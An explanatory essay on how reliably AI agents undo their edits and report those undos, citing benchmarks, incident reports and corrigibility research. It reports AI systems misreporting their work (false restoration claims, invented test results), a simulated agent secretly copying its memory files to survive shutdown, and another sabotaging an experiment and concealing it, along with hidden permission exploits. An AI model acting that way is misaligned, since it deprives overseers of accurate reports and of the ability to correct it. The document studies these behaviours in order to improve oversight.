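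| Accuracy per token | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 61% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 99.99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.999% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

For 99% of its 5,000-token copies to be perfect, the model could afford only about one error in 500,000 tokens.

Real errors aren't independent, since they cluster around odd spellings and repeated blocks. This makes perfect copies more common for the same average accuracy. If the errors in the 5,000-token example came in groups of five, about 90% of the copies would be perfect, and most of the others would have five mistakes each. (The accuracy figures are invented, so the table doesn't tell us how often any real model fails.)

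### Edits that should cancel out

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, came closer to measuring an undo with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that pairs each edit with an inverse edit that should return the document to its original form. It has 2,125 editing tasks and 310 real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, drawn from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. In one task, a model splits a nonprofit's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order.

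Each round trip works as follows:

1. The model receives the document, along with some related documents it doesn't need, and carries out the first edit.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives the edited document and carries out the inverse edit.
3. A program compares the result with the original and gives it a score from 0 to 100.
4. The result, including any mistakes, goes into the next round trip, usually with a different edit.

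Laban and colleagues ran ten round trips, or 20 edits, for each document.

Each domain has its own scoring program. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all. A document can therefore score 100 and still fail a byte-for-byte comparison with the original.

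They also tested whether a language model could do the scoring instead. On documents of about the right length, GPT-5.4's ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. Asking a second model whether a reconstructed file matches the original may therefore be a weak check, even when the original is available.

### The bookkeeping file

Some of the edits can't be reversed from the edited document alone. If a model sorts a document's eight sections alphabetically, they could have started in any of $8! = 40{,}320$ orders, and the sorted version doesn't show which. Laban and colleagues therefore tell the model to write the original order in a separate file, such as "original_order.csv", so that the second session can restore it. They use this method extensively.

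The bookkeeping file records the prior state but is much smaller than a snapshot, because the agent only has to save what the action will destroy. Sorting destroys only the order of the sections, and 16 bits are enough to identify one order out of 40,320. Overwriting the document would destroy the text too, so the record would have to contain the text.

The model also has to save the information needed for the reversal at the right time. In DELEGATE-52, the instruction for the first edit asks for the bookkeeping file, but a user who asks an agent to sort a document doesn't normally add that they may want the old order back.

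### How much the models lost

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the average scores of five of them and how often each lost at least 10 points in the first round trip.

| Model | Score after 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | Lost 10+ points in the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 13.9% |
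| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 77.2% |

After ten round trips, the top three models had lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. A single undo is more like one round trip, in which the top three lost between 3 and 6 points.

Most round trips went almost perfectly, and the average losses mainly reflect a few that went badly. Drops of 10 points or more in one round trip accounted for over 80% of every model's total loss. So a user who has seen an agent rebuild three files correctly can't assume that the fourth will be nearly right.

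The kind of damage also varied by model. Missing content made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Anthropic's two Claude 4.6 models. The rest of the Claude models' loss was content that was still there but wrong. A user is less likely to notice wrong content than missing content, because the document still has about the right length and number of entries.

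The models did best on Python code, where 17 of the 19 still scored at least 98 after ten round trips. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored that high in only 11 of the 52 domains. Documents that were mostly prose degraded more than structured ones. Repetitive documents did slightly better than others, which seems to contradict Wen and colleagues' results. But in a real table the values differ even though the column names repeat, which may help a model track its position. DELEGATE-52 also gives partial credit, whereas Wen and colleagues counted only perfect copies.

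Larger documents lost more of their content. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 after one round trip and 91.4 after ten. With documents of about 10,000 tokens, it scored 90.1 after one and 59.9 after ten. Repeating the same edit did much less harm than switching between edits. GPT-5.4 kept over 85% of the content after ten repeats of one edit, compared with 67% when the edits varied.

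Results were far worse for images in a small test with six photographs. One edit, for example, gave a tree autumn colors, and the reverse edit turned it green again. None of the nine models scored above 65 after one round trip.

### Why tools didn't help

An agent with tools can run a short program that changes only the relevant parts of a document instead of retyping it all. Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average after ten round trips. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without. After a single round trip, it scored 89.2 with tools and 94.3 without.

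One reason is that the models often wrote out whole files anyway. GPT-5.4 did this in 49% of tasks and used code alone in 45%. For GPT-4.1, an older model, the figures were 75% and 10%. The models also processed two to five times as much input when they used tools. Laban and colleagues had also left out tasks that a short program could complete, so code could help less.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up to the study, warns against applying the result to commercial agents. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with simplified tools, and notes that real products can add checks and specialized tools. The caution is fair, but the follow-up gives no scores for such products.

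The tool test also doesn't cover an agent that copies back a saved file, which is a much easier task. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated snapshots for 15 recorded file edits, all 15 files came back exactly. Laban and colleagues mention saving the original as a possible way to cheat. If developers trained a model on the paper's tasks, it might learn to keep a copy of the original inside the edited document, which would make the inverse edit trivial. Keeping a copy would defeat a test of editing, but an agent that may have to undo its work should keep one somewhere.

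### How far the results apply to a real undo

DELEGATE-52 scores the whole round trip, so a low score doesn't show whether the first edit or the inverse caused the damage. A high score can also mislead, because a model that does only part of the first edit has less to reverse. According to a check by GPT-5.4, this happened in about one step in six.

DELEGATE-52 also measures edits that the model was told to make, not claims to have undone something. Its second instruction describes exactly what to do, such as merging the files in date order. An agent told to "undo that" has a harder task because it must work out what it changed, but it may still have the original text in its context, which the second session in DELEGATE-52 never has. OpenAI's reversion tests are closer to what a user would ask for, though their scores don't separate reconstruction from restoration.

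The models that Laban and colleagues tested are also getting old. The newest date from early 2026, and later models probably lose less, since OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. There don't seem to be any published DELEGATE-52 scores for the models of late 2026. *RevGuard* (2026), a November paper on safer document editing, still cites the original study as evidence that documents degrade over long editing sessions. On *DocOps* (2026), a separate benchmark from July, agents' performance also fell substantially when they had to keep track of more steps and preserve more of a document's structure.

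### Rewriting less of the file

An agent can avoid many copying errors by changing only the part of a file that needs to change. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system that limits a writing agent to a short passage of a manuscript and keeps the edit only if the document still compiles and passes a check on its evidence. In all 16 pairs of documents where the facts had to stay the same, readers preferred the limited edit to a rewritten section, although both fixed the original fault. The test was small and used short articles and a single model.

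The earlier calculation suggests why this works. If an agent replaces 20 tokens in a 5,000-token file, the software leaves the other 4,980 unchanged, so the agent has to get only those 20 right. At 99.99% accuracy per token, it will do so 99.8% of the time.

Small edits are easier to undo than whole-file overwrites. A search-and-replace call contains both the old and new text of the passage it changes, so the agent can restore the exact wording as long as the call stays in its context. A call that overwrites the whole file contains only the new text.

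## Whether agents report their undo operations accurately

When an agent undoes a change, it can get the file wrong, the report wrong, or both. For example, it might rebuild a file perfectly but claim to have restored it from a backup that never existed.

Whether some reports are false depends on the definition of undo. If an agent rebuilds a file and the user would accept the result, "I've reverted the change" is true on the looser view of undo but false on the strict one. "I restored the file from a backup" is false on both views if there was no backup.

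### Four kinds of false report

| What the agent did | What it reported | What the user is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt the file | It restored the file | Skip checking for copying errors |
| Undid part of the change | It undid everything | Build on top of whatever is left |
| Nothing, or an undo that had no effect | It undid the change | Carry on with the mistake still in place |
| Overlooked a working way to recover | Recovery is impossible | Give up on data that still exists |

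In the best-documented case, an agent wrongly said that recovery was impossible. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building software by chatting with an AI, deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent first told Lemkin a rollback would not work. In a post quoted in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

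The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which says that a rollback includes "any database changes". The same passage describes the rollback as affecting the development environment, so it may not have been obvious that it would restore a production database, but the agent didn't say it was unsure.

Sometimes an agent is right that a file can't be recovered. When Rowe (2026) asked Claude to export some slides as a PDF, the conversion overwrote an existing PDF with the same name. Claude said the original was unrecoverable because there was no Git history, trash or backup, and by Rowe's account this was correct. Rowe could have checked the claim by looking in each of those places.

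Users have also described undos that had no effect. In *Closing a chat restores deleted files*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, vibe-qa reported that the agent had emptied a data file, although the chat displayed its full contents. The user asked for a revert and confirmed it, but the file was still empty. Since the user confirmed the revert, this may have been a fault in Cursor's revert feature and not a false statement by the model. Either way, the tool gave the user reason to think the data was back.

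The thread's main complaint is about a separate problem, in which files that the user, vibe-qa, had told the agent to delete reappeared when vibe-qa closed the chat. The agent had created the files itself. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, acknowledged a similar bug that reverses any changes the user hasn't explicitly accepted. So an agent could correctly report that it has removed its files, and the files could still return soon afterward.

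A user of Google's Antigravity described a more elaborate failure in *Antigravity bug* (2026). The agent displayed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then reported that its tests had passed and quoted their output line by line. The user searched the machine but found neither new file, including the one that was supposed to contain the tests. Neither filename appeared in the project's history. The agent was adding a feature rather than undoing a change, but an agent that invents test results for a missing file could presumably also falsely report that it had restored a file.

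An agent can honestly mistake a partial undo for a complete one. For example, after the soft reset that loses Git's merge markers, an agent could compare all the files, find them unchanged, and report a full undo. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case that looks deliberate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played an agent whose operator was shutting it down. The agent copied its memory files to a public repository and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to remove the public backup, it removed the visible request but also made a secret copy, and wrote in its reasoning that it wouldn't disclose this.

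Documented cases of an agent rebuilding a file and claiming to have restored it are hard to find. They may not be rare, though, because this kind of false report is the hardest to notice. The Cursor user could see that the file was empty, and Lemkin could try the rollback. But a rebuilt file looks fine, so catching the false claim requires either the original or a log of what the agent ran.

The closest case is another simulation by Lynch and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the research agent on a fictional project to remove certain internal representations from a model during training, and it had objected to the experiment. Before the run, it put a substitute for the approved data file where the training program would load it. The substitute had the right shape but contained only zeros, so the training removed nothing. Gemini then posted the status "COMPLETED successfully" without mentioning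 the substitution, so its report gave the team no reason to doubt the file.

### What developers have measured

No published study appears to measure how often agents report a reconstruction as a restoration. Measurements of false reports about work in general give some idea of how common the problem might be.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks and looked for misleading statements in each model's final message, including false claims about actions it had completed, checks it had run, tools it had, and work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's rate of misleading statements was four times Astra's. In a simpler test, where the task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra.

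OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to elicit dishonesty, and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage it. The rates in ordinary use are therefore probably lower. OpenAI also doesn't count undo reports separately, so the fourfold difference might be larger or smaller for those reports.

The simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work is closer to ordinary use. A monitoring model gave low-severity flags to 13.62% of Astra's continuations and 19.46% of Sol's. OpenAI lists claiming success too readily as a typical low-severity problem, but the flags also cover many other behaviors. The monitor relied partly on each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Astra's lower rate may therefore be partly due to the monitor missing more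 of its misbehavior. A study of undo reports could avoid this problem by comparing the reports with the files on disk.

An agent that has made a false report may also repeat it when questioned. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra on a simulated research task, and OpenAI reported the results in its system card. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

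To test Claude Sonnet 5.5 for honesty, Anthropic had another model review about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behavior. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on most of its honesty tests.

Even a precise rate of false reports wouldn't tell a user how far to trust the word "restored". That also depends on how often the agent has to rebuild things. Let $r$ be the share of undos that are reconstructions and $m$ the share of those that the agent reports as restorations. If the agent describes every real restoration correctly, the chance that a report of restoration is true is

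$$\frac{1 - r}{(1 - r) + rm}.$$

| Share of undos that are reconstructions | Agent misreports 40% of them | Agent misreports 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 96% |
| 90% | 22% | 53% |

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that snapshots would make an agent's reports more trustworthy even if the model didn't change. When an agent says "restored", it is more likely to be right if it rarely reconstructs anything but misreports 40% of its reconstructions than if it reconstructs nearly everything and misreports 10%.

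### Losing track of where text came from

One explanation for false reports is that the model can't distinguish copying from guessing. When it retypes a file, it produces text the same way whether the source is an old tool result, a summary, or its general knowledge of what such files contain, and nothing in the output marks the difference. Compaction could make this worse because a summary might mention a 30-second timeout without recording whether the agent read that value or assumed it.

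Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, describes a similar confusion about sources. A user asked whether Anthropic's API would reject two user messages in a row. The model said it wouldn't, then changed its answer based on a rule it remembered from Anthropic's documentation. When the user asked for a test, the API accepted the messages. The rule was out of date, and the model had treated it much like a page it had just read.

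This explanation fits a reconstruction reported as a restoration better than it fits the invented Antigravity test results, because those were supposed to come from a command the agent had just run.

### Taking silence for success

An agent may also infer that an undo worked because the command produced no error. Suppose the agent copies a backup over the damaged settings file and the copy succeeds. If the backup was made after the overwrite, the old settings are still missing, and the agent would have to read the file to find out.

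In an example from Anthropic, Mythos Preview reported that a training run had completed and reached 100% of its target. When the user doubted this, the model looked again and realized it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. It should also have noticed that another measurement was too high for a finished run.

The Antigravity agent offered an explanation of this kind when the user confronted it. It said that its file tool had reported "Created file" while the change was still a proposal waiting for approval. This might be part of the cause, but it can't be the whole cause, because the files were also missing after the user had approved them. The explanation also came from the same model that had just invented test results, and an agent's explanation of a false report may be no better founded than the report itself.

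### Rewards for good news

Training could also teach a model to report success whether or not it has evidence for it. If the people or models that grade its work prefer "I restored the file" to "I had no copy, so I rewrote it", and rarely check which is true, the first answer gets higher scores. The model could then give a false report without planning to mislead anyone, because it has learned that tasks usually end with a confident summary. Rewarding truthful reports in training would counteract this tendency.

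There is some mixed evidence on how training affects misbehavior. Anthropic took recorded sessions in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehavior, and had both the final model and the version from before it was trained as an assistant continue them. The final version cheated on tasks and went beyond the user's request more often, but it engaged in deception and concealment slightly less often. In at least some cases, Anthropic could trace bad behavior to training examples that had rewarded something very similar. It warns that the earlier version's natural behavior in long coding sessions is hard to define.

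So the training of this particular model seems to have encouraged cutting corners more than lying about it. Either could lead to a false undo report. An agent that cuts corners by saying "restored" without comparing the result with the original still gives the user a false report.

### Intending to deceive

In a few cases, the written record suggests that the model knew its report was misleading. Before substituting the zeros, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should "intervene subtly", because cancelling the job openly would alert the team. It later considered mentioning the zeros in its summary but decided not to. It interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid something in 1 of 20 runs. Ten other models hid nothing in a combined 200 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered openly.

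Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce misbehavior, and in 12 of its 20 runs Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test. It had also objected to the experiment on moral grounds. An agent that has overwritten a settings file has no such objection, so these rates can't be generalized to ordinary undos. The runs do show that at least one recent model could plan and deliver a misleading status report.

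Anthropic found that, in real internal use, earlier versions of Mythos Preview took actions they seemed to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. It found no clear case in the final version. In one case, an earlier version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, designed the exploit to disable itself after running, and made sure its edits wouldn't appear in Git's change history.

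As these cases show, an exact undo can still be a problem if the agent never mentions the change or the undo. The user has the right files but no way of knowing what happened to them in the meantime.

The Replit case is a poor fit for deliberate concealment. An agent that wanted to hide its mistake would have played down the damage, but this one called it "a catastrophic failure" and exaggerated how permanent it was. It more likely didn't know what the rollback covered. (It also said that it had panicked, but that is the agent's own account of its behavior and shouldn't count for much.)

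### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would give an agent the settings-file task many times, sometimes with a snapshot and sometimes without, ask it to undo its change, and compare its report with the harness's log. The log makes scoring fairly easy. A command that copies a file from a snapshot is restoration, and a write call that contains all 52 lines of text is usually reconstruction. The researchers could then change one thing at a time:

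| Change to the task | False reports should fall if the cause is |
|---|---|
| Label all text in the context with its source | Losing track of where text came from |
| Return a comparison with the original file after each undo | Taking silence for success |
| Use a version of the model from before it was trained on agent tasks | Rewards for good news |
| Tell the agent that admitting to a reconstruction has no bad consequences | Intending to deceive, or a habit that responds to incentives |

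Lynch and colleagues tried something like the last change in a different setting. They gave models transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, and asked them to label whether it had complied. The right label was always "non-compliant". In one condition, the judging model learned that transcripts with this label would be used to train the refusals away, and in another, the consequence was reversed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time in the first condition and 3.3% in the second.

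Both conditions used the same transcripts, so an inability to read them can't explain the difference. Without the sentence about consequences, Opus 4.8 was still wrong 18.9% of the time, often because it read the instructions loosely. Similarly, some misreported undos might depend on the consequences while others don't. The researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how an agent would report on a settings file.

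A trained habit would be harder to distinguish from an intention, because both could respond to incentives. The model's internal activity might help. In one of Anthropic's cases, an early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain records, but its overly broad search returned the answer to its task. The model used the answer and widened its stated margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic found no internal signs of wrongdoing when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Signs associated with cheating appeared once it had seen the answer, and signs associated with avoiding suspicion appeared while it was choosing the margin.

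Direct questions are less useful for this purpose. Gemini admitted the substitution when the fictional project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary left out any local changes. That admission made the questions worth asking, but an agent that had forgotten to mention the substitution would probably have given the same answer.

### What an honest report would say

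For the settings file with its 12 uncommitted lines, one sentence is enough for an honest report on each way of undoing the overwrite.

| Route | Honest report |
|---|---|
| Copy back a snapshot | "I copied the file back from a snapshot taken just before my edit, and its contents and permissions match what was recorded then." |
| Check out yesterday's commit | "I put back yesterday's committed version, so the 12 lines you added this morning are missing, and the line endings and permissions may be wrong." |
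| Retype from the conversation | "I had no saved copy, so I retyped the file from the text I read earlier, and I can't confirm that the wording, line endings or permissions match." |
| Write a new file that passes the tests | "I couldn't recover your file, so I wrote a new one that passes the tests, but its settings and comments may differ from yours." |

From each sentence, the user learns which source the agent used and what might be wrong. But the agent can report a match only if the harness recorded a hash and the permissions before the edit. It can mention the 12 lines only if it read the file or checked for uncommitted changes before overwriting it. If it did neither, it should write, "Any changes you hadn't committed are gone."

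When a recovery fails, the agent should list what it tried. If the agent had told Lemkin "I found no Git history or backup, and I haven't tried the platform's rollback" instead of "Recovery is impossible," he would have had a reason to try the rollback rather than stop.

Developers could also define words such as "restored" precisely and let agents say they aren't sure. In the labeling experiment, a stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. An explicit option to decline also helped, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time with that option.

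A description of what the agent did is probably safer than a one-word status. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an accurate account of another model's refusal and then labeled that model compliant, which would have misled anyone who read only the label. The harness could also attach its own record to every undo report, with the command that ran, the source of the text, and the result of comparing the hashes. The user would then not have to rely on the agent for these facts.

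## Why recoverable states matter for human control

If an agent falsely reports that it has restored a settings file, its user may lose an afternoon. A false report matters more when the agent runs a company's servers or helps train other AI systems, because people use such reports to decide whether to step in. Research on keeping AI systems under human control predates today's agents, and some of it deals directly with whether an agent can return to its starting state.

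### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They list four things that such a system must do at a minimum:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least notify the programmers
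- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems

These conditions are about correcting the system itself, while an undo corrects the effects of its actions. Shutting an agent down leaves those effects in place, so a database it has overwritten stays overwritten.

The conditions extend fairly naturally to undo. Snapshots are a safety measure, so an agent that notices the nightly backup has been failing should tell someone. An agent that hands work to subagents whose edits nobody is saving makes that work harder to correct. An agent that knowingly presents a reconstruction as a restoration deceives the people in charge of it. Doing so by mistake isn't deception, but it leaves them just as misinformed.

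### What people need in order to repair a mistake

To repair what an agent has done, people have to find out what it changed, and they need a way back to a state they can accept:

$$\Pr(\text{repair}) = \Pr(\text{they find out}) \times \Pr(\text{they can still recover} \mid \text{they find out}).$$

A false claim of undo lowers both factors. Suppose an agent fails to undo a change and says so. The user takes this in 95% of the time, and a usable snapshot still exists in 80% of those cases, so the chance of repair is 76%. Now suppose the agent says it has reverted the change. The user discovers the damage only 30% of the time, usually weeks later, when half the snapshots have expired. The chance of repair falls to 15%. (The numbers are invented.)

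Recoverable states affect how closely people have to supervise an agent. If people can reverse what it does, they can let it work and check the results afterwards instead of having to catch each mistake before it happens. False reports of undos take away much of this advantage, even when they are rare. If 2% of an agent's 500 undo reports are false, only 10 are wrong, but a supervisor who can't tell which ones has to check all 500.

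### Why an agent might prevent an undo

Soares and colleagues worried about systems that have a reason to resist correction. A system that maximizes some measure of success will usually score higher if it keeps running, so by default it has an incentive to avoid being shut down. Designers could reward it for shutting down when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues proved that if this reward is too low, the system will sacrifice some of its score to stop people from pressing the button, and if it's too high, the system will do the same to get the button pressed, perhaps even doing harm on purpose so that people press it.

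The same arithmetic applies to undo. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for moving a database, but there's a 30% chance that people will roll the move back, in which case it earns $c$ points instead. If it leaves the snapshot alone, its expected score is $7 + 0.3c$. If it deletes the snapshot, which takes effort worth one point, nobody can roll the move back and it scores 9. Deleting the snapshot gives a higher expected score whenever $c$ is below about 6.7. If the agent could instead use one point's worth of effort to guarantee a rollback, for instance by planting an error, it would score $c - 1$, which is better than leaving the snapshot alone whenever $c$ is above about 11.4.

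Setting $c$ to 10 removes both incentives, and Soares and colleagues consider a similar balance. But the agent then earns 10 points whether or not the snapshot works, so it has no reason to meet their third condition, which requires it to fix a broken snapshot. They found no design that met all their requirements.

They expected these problems only in systems autonomous and intelligent enough to think of disabling the button. Gemini 3.1 Pro did something close to this when it secretly copied its memory files in the simulated shutdown described earlier.

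Soares and colleagues also doubted that developers could fix the problem by adding penalties for deception. A system that still gains from misleading people will look for ways to do it that the penalties don't cover. They compared adding such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. An agent that loses points for falsely saying "restored" might learn to say "everything is back to normal" instead.

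Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reported little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. It proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance, using the agent's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. This method deals with changes to the agent's goals, so it wouldn't bring back a file the agent had overwritten.

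### Training an agent to find its way back

Researchers in reinforcement learning became interested in reversibility because a robot learns by attempting a task many times, and someone has to put everything back between attempts. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had the robot learn to do this itself. They trained a forward policy (a rule for choosing actions) that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns to the start.

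1. The forward policy proposes an action $a$ in the current state $s$.
2. The reset policy estimates how well it could get back afterwards, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$. If a reset simply succeeds or fails, this is roughly the probability of success.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the software blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. This is an early abort.
4. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the environment by hand.

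With a threshold of 0.4, a coding agent built this way might overwrite a committed file (estimate 0.95) but not a file with uncommitted work and no copy (estimate 0.1).

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. A simulated robot arm that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets as one trained the usual way, and eventually did as well. A simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended up performing better, probably because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

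Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. That's acceptable in a simulator but not in a folder with somebody's only copy of a thesis. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so it doesn't distinguish a misplaced block from a broken wine glass.

A reset policy returns to an earlier state by taking actions, without a saved copy of that state. It needs only the location of a puck's starting point to move the puck back there, but it would need the whole earlier text of a file to return the file to its earlier state.

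### Measuring the options an action destroys

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract reward when an agent makes other states harder to reach, rather than training it to go back. The agent's reward at each step is its task reward minus $\beta d$, where $d$ measures the damage and $\beta$ sets how much the damage counts.

Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest version it's 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it can't. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

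$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

This measure averages, over all possible states, how much less reachable each state is now than it would be from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero, so they can't offset losses.

Take a settings file that can be in four states:

- A: the user's original file, with no copy
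- B: the agent's version, with a saved copy of the original
- C: the agent's version, with no copy
- D: no file and no copy

The baseline is state A. From A or B, the agent can reach any of the four states. From C or D, it can reach only C or D, because the original text is gone.

| State to reach | From A (baseline) | From B | Loss in B | From C | Loss in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
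| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0 | | 0.5 |

Suppose that replacing the file earns 1 point, saving a copy first subtracts 0.1, and $\beta$ is 2. Overwriting the file without a copy earns $1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$, while saving a copy first earns $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. The agent learns to save a copy even though nobody wrote a rule about backups.

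Krakovna and colleagues also use a discounted version, in which a state counts for less the more steps it takes to reach. If each possible move in the example takes one step and each step multiplies reachability by 0.9, the penalty is 0.025 for B and 0.475 for C. The agent then receives a small penalty even for a change it can reverse.

A simpler penalty checks only whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way, and no push could be exactly reversed because pushing the box back would leave the agent on the other side of it. With the simpler penalty, the agent took the short route and jammed the box in a corner, while with relative reachability it took a slightly longer route and left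 the box where it could still be moved.

### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started. This works if the agent is the only thing that changes its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't get back to the starting state. An agent with a relative reachability penalty and this baseline took the dish off the belt, even though this didn't help it reach its own goal any sooner. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. An office agent with the same penalty might lock a shared folder to stop a colleague from permanently deleting an old draft.

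Another option is the inaction baseline, the state that would exist by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can reward an agent for canceling the useful effects of its own work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so if the penalty counted the rescue as a change, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an agent that has rescued an old database from scheduled deletion might put it back on the deletion list as soon as the task is marked complete.

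The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each action only once, when it takes it. After it rescues the vase, the next comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already safe, so breaking it would count as new damage. Some damage takes time to appear, as when an agent puts a vase on the belt and it falls two steps later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also compare how the two worlds would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. Relative reachability with this baseline was among the best-performing combinations across their tests.

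The drawback of penalizing a change only once is that the penalty encourages the agent to keep an undo possible but gives it no reason to carry one out. Suppose the agent changes the settings file from A to B and the change turns out to be a mistake. The agent has already received any penalty, and the next baseline includes its own version of the file, so it gets no reward for going back to A. A person still has to ask for the undo, or the task reward has to cover it.

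Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as harmless. The same problem could arise with an agent halfway through moving a database, if stopping would corrupt the data anyway.

### When the description of the state is too coarse

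The penalty can only count differences that appear in the description of the state. Suppose the software describes the settings file only as "present and passes the tests" or "missing". States A and C then have the same description, as long as the agent's version passes the tests. Call this shared description $F$. The penalty for moving from A to C becomes

$$d(F; F) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(F; s) - R(F; s),\, 0\big) = 0.$$

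The value was 0.5 when the description distinguished restoring an earlier state from reconstructing it. An agent could overwrite the user's file, write a plausible replacement from memory, and incur no penalty, even though the user's 12 uncommitted lines are lost.

A learned reset policy can fail in the same way. Eysenbach and colleagues write that the method has succeeded if "we cannot distinguish" the state after a reset from the state at the start. In their robot simulations, a reset counted as successful if its score was above 0.7. For the simulated cheetah, this score depended partly on how close it was to the starting point and whether it was standing. That test is reasonable for a cheetah, but for a file, the result depends on how the two states are compared. A test suite may find no difference when a hash would show one.

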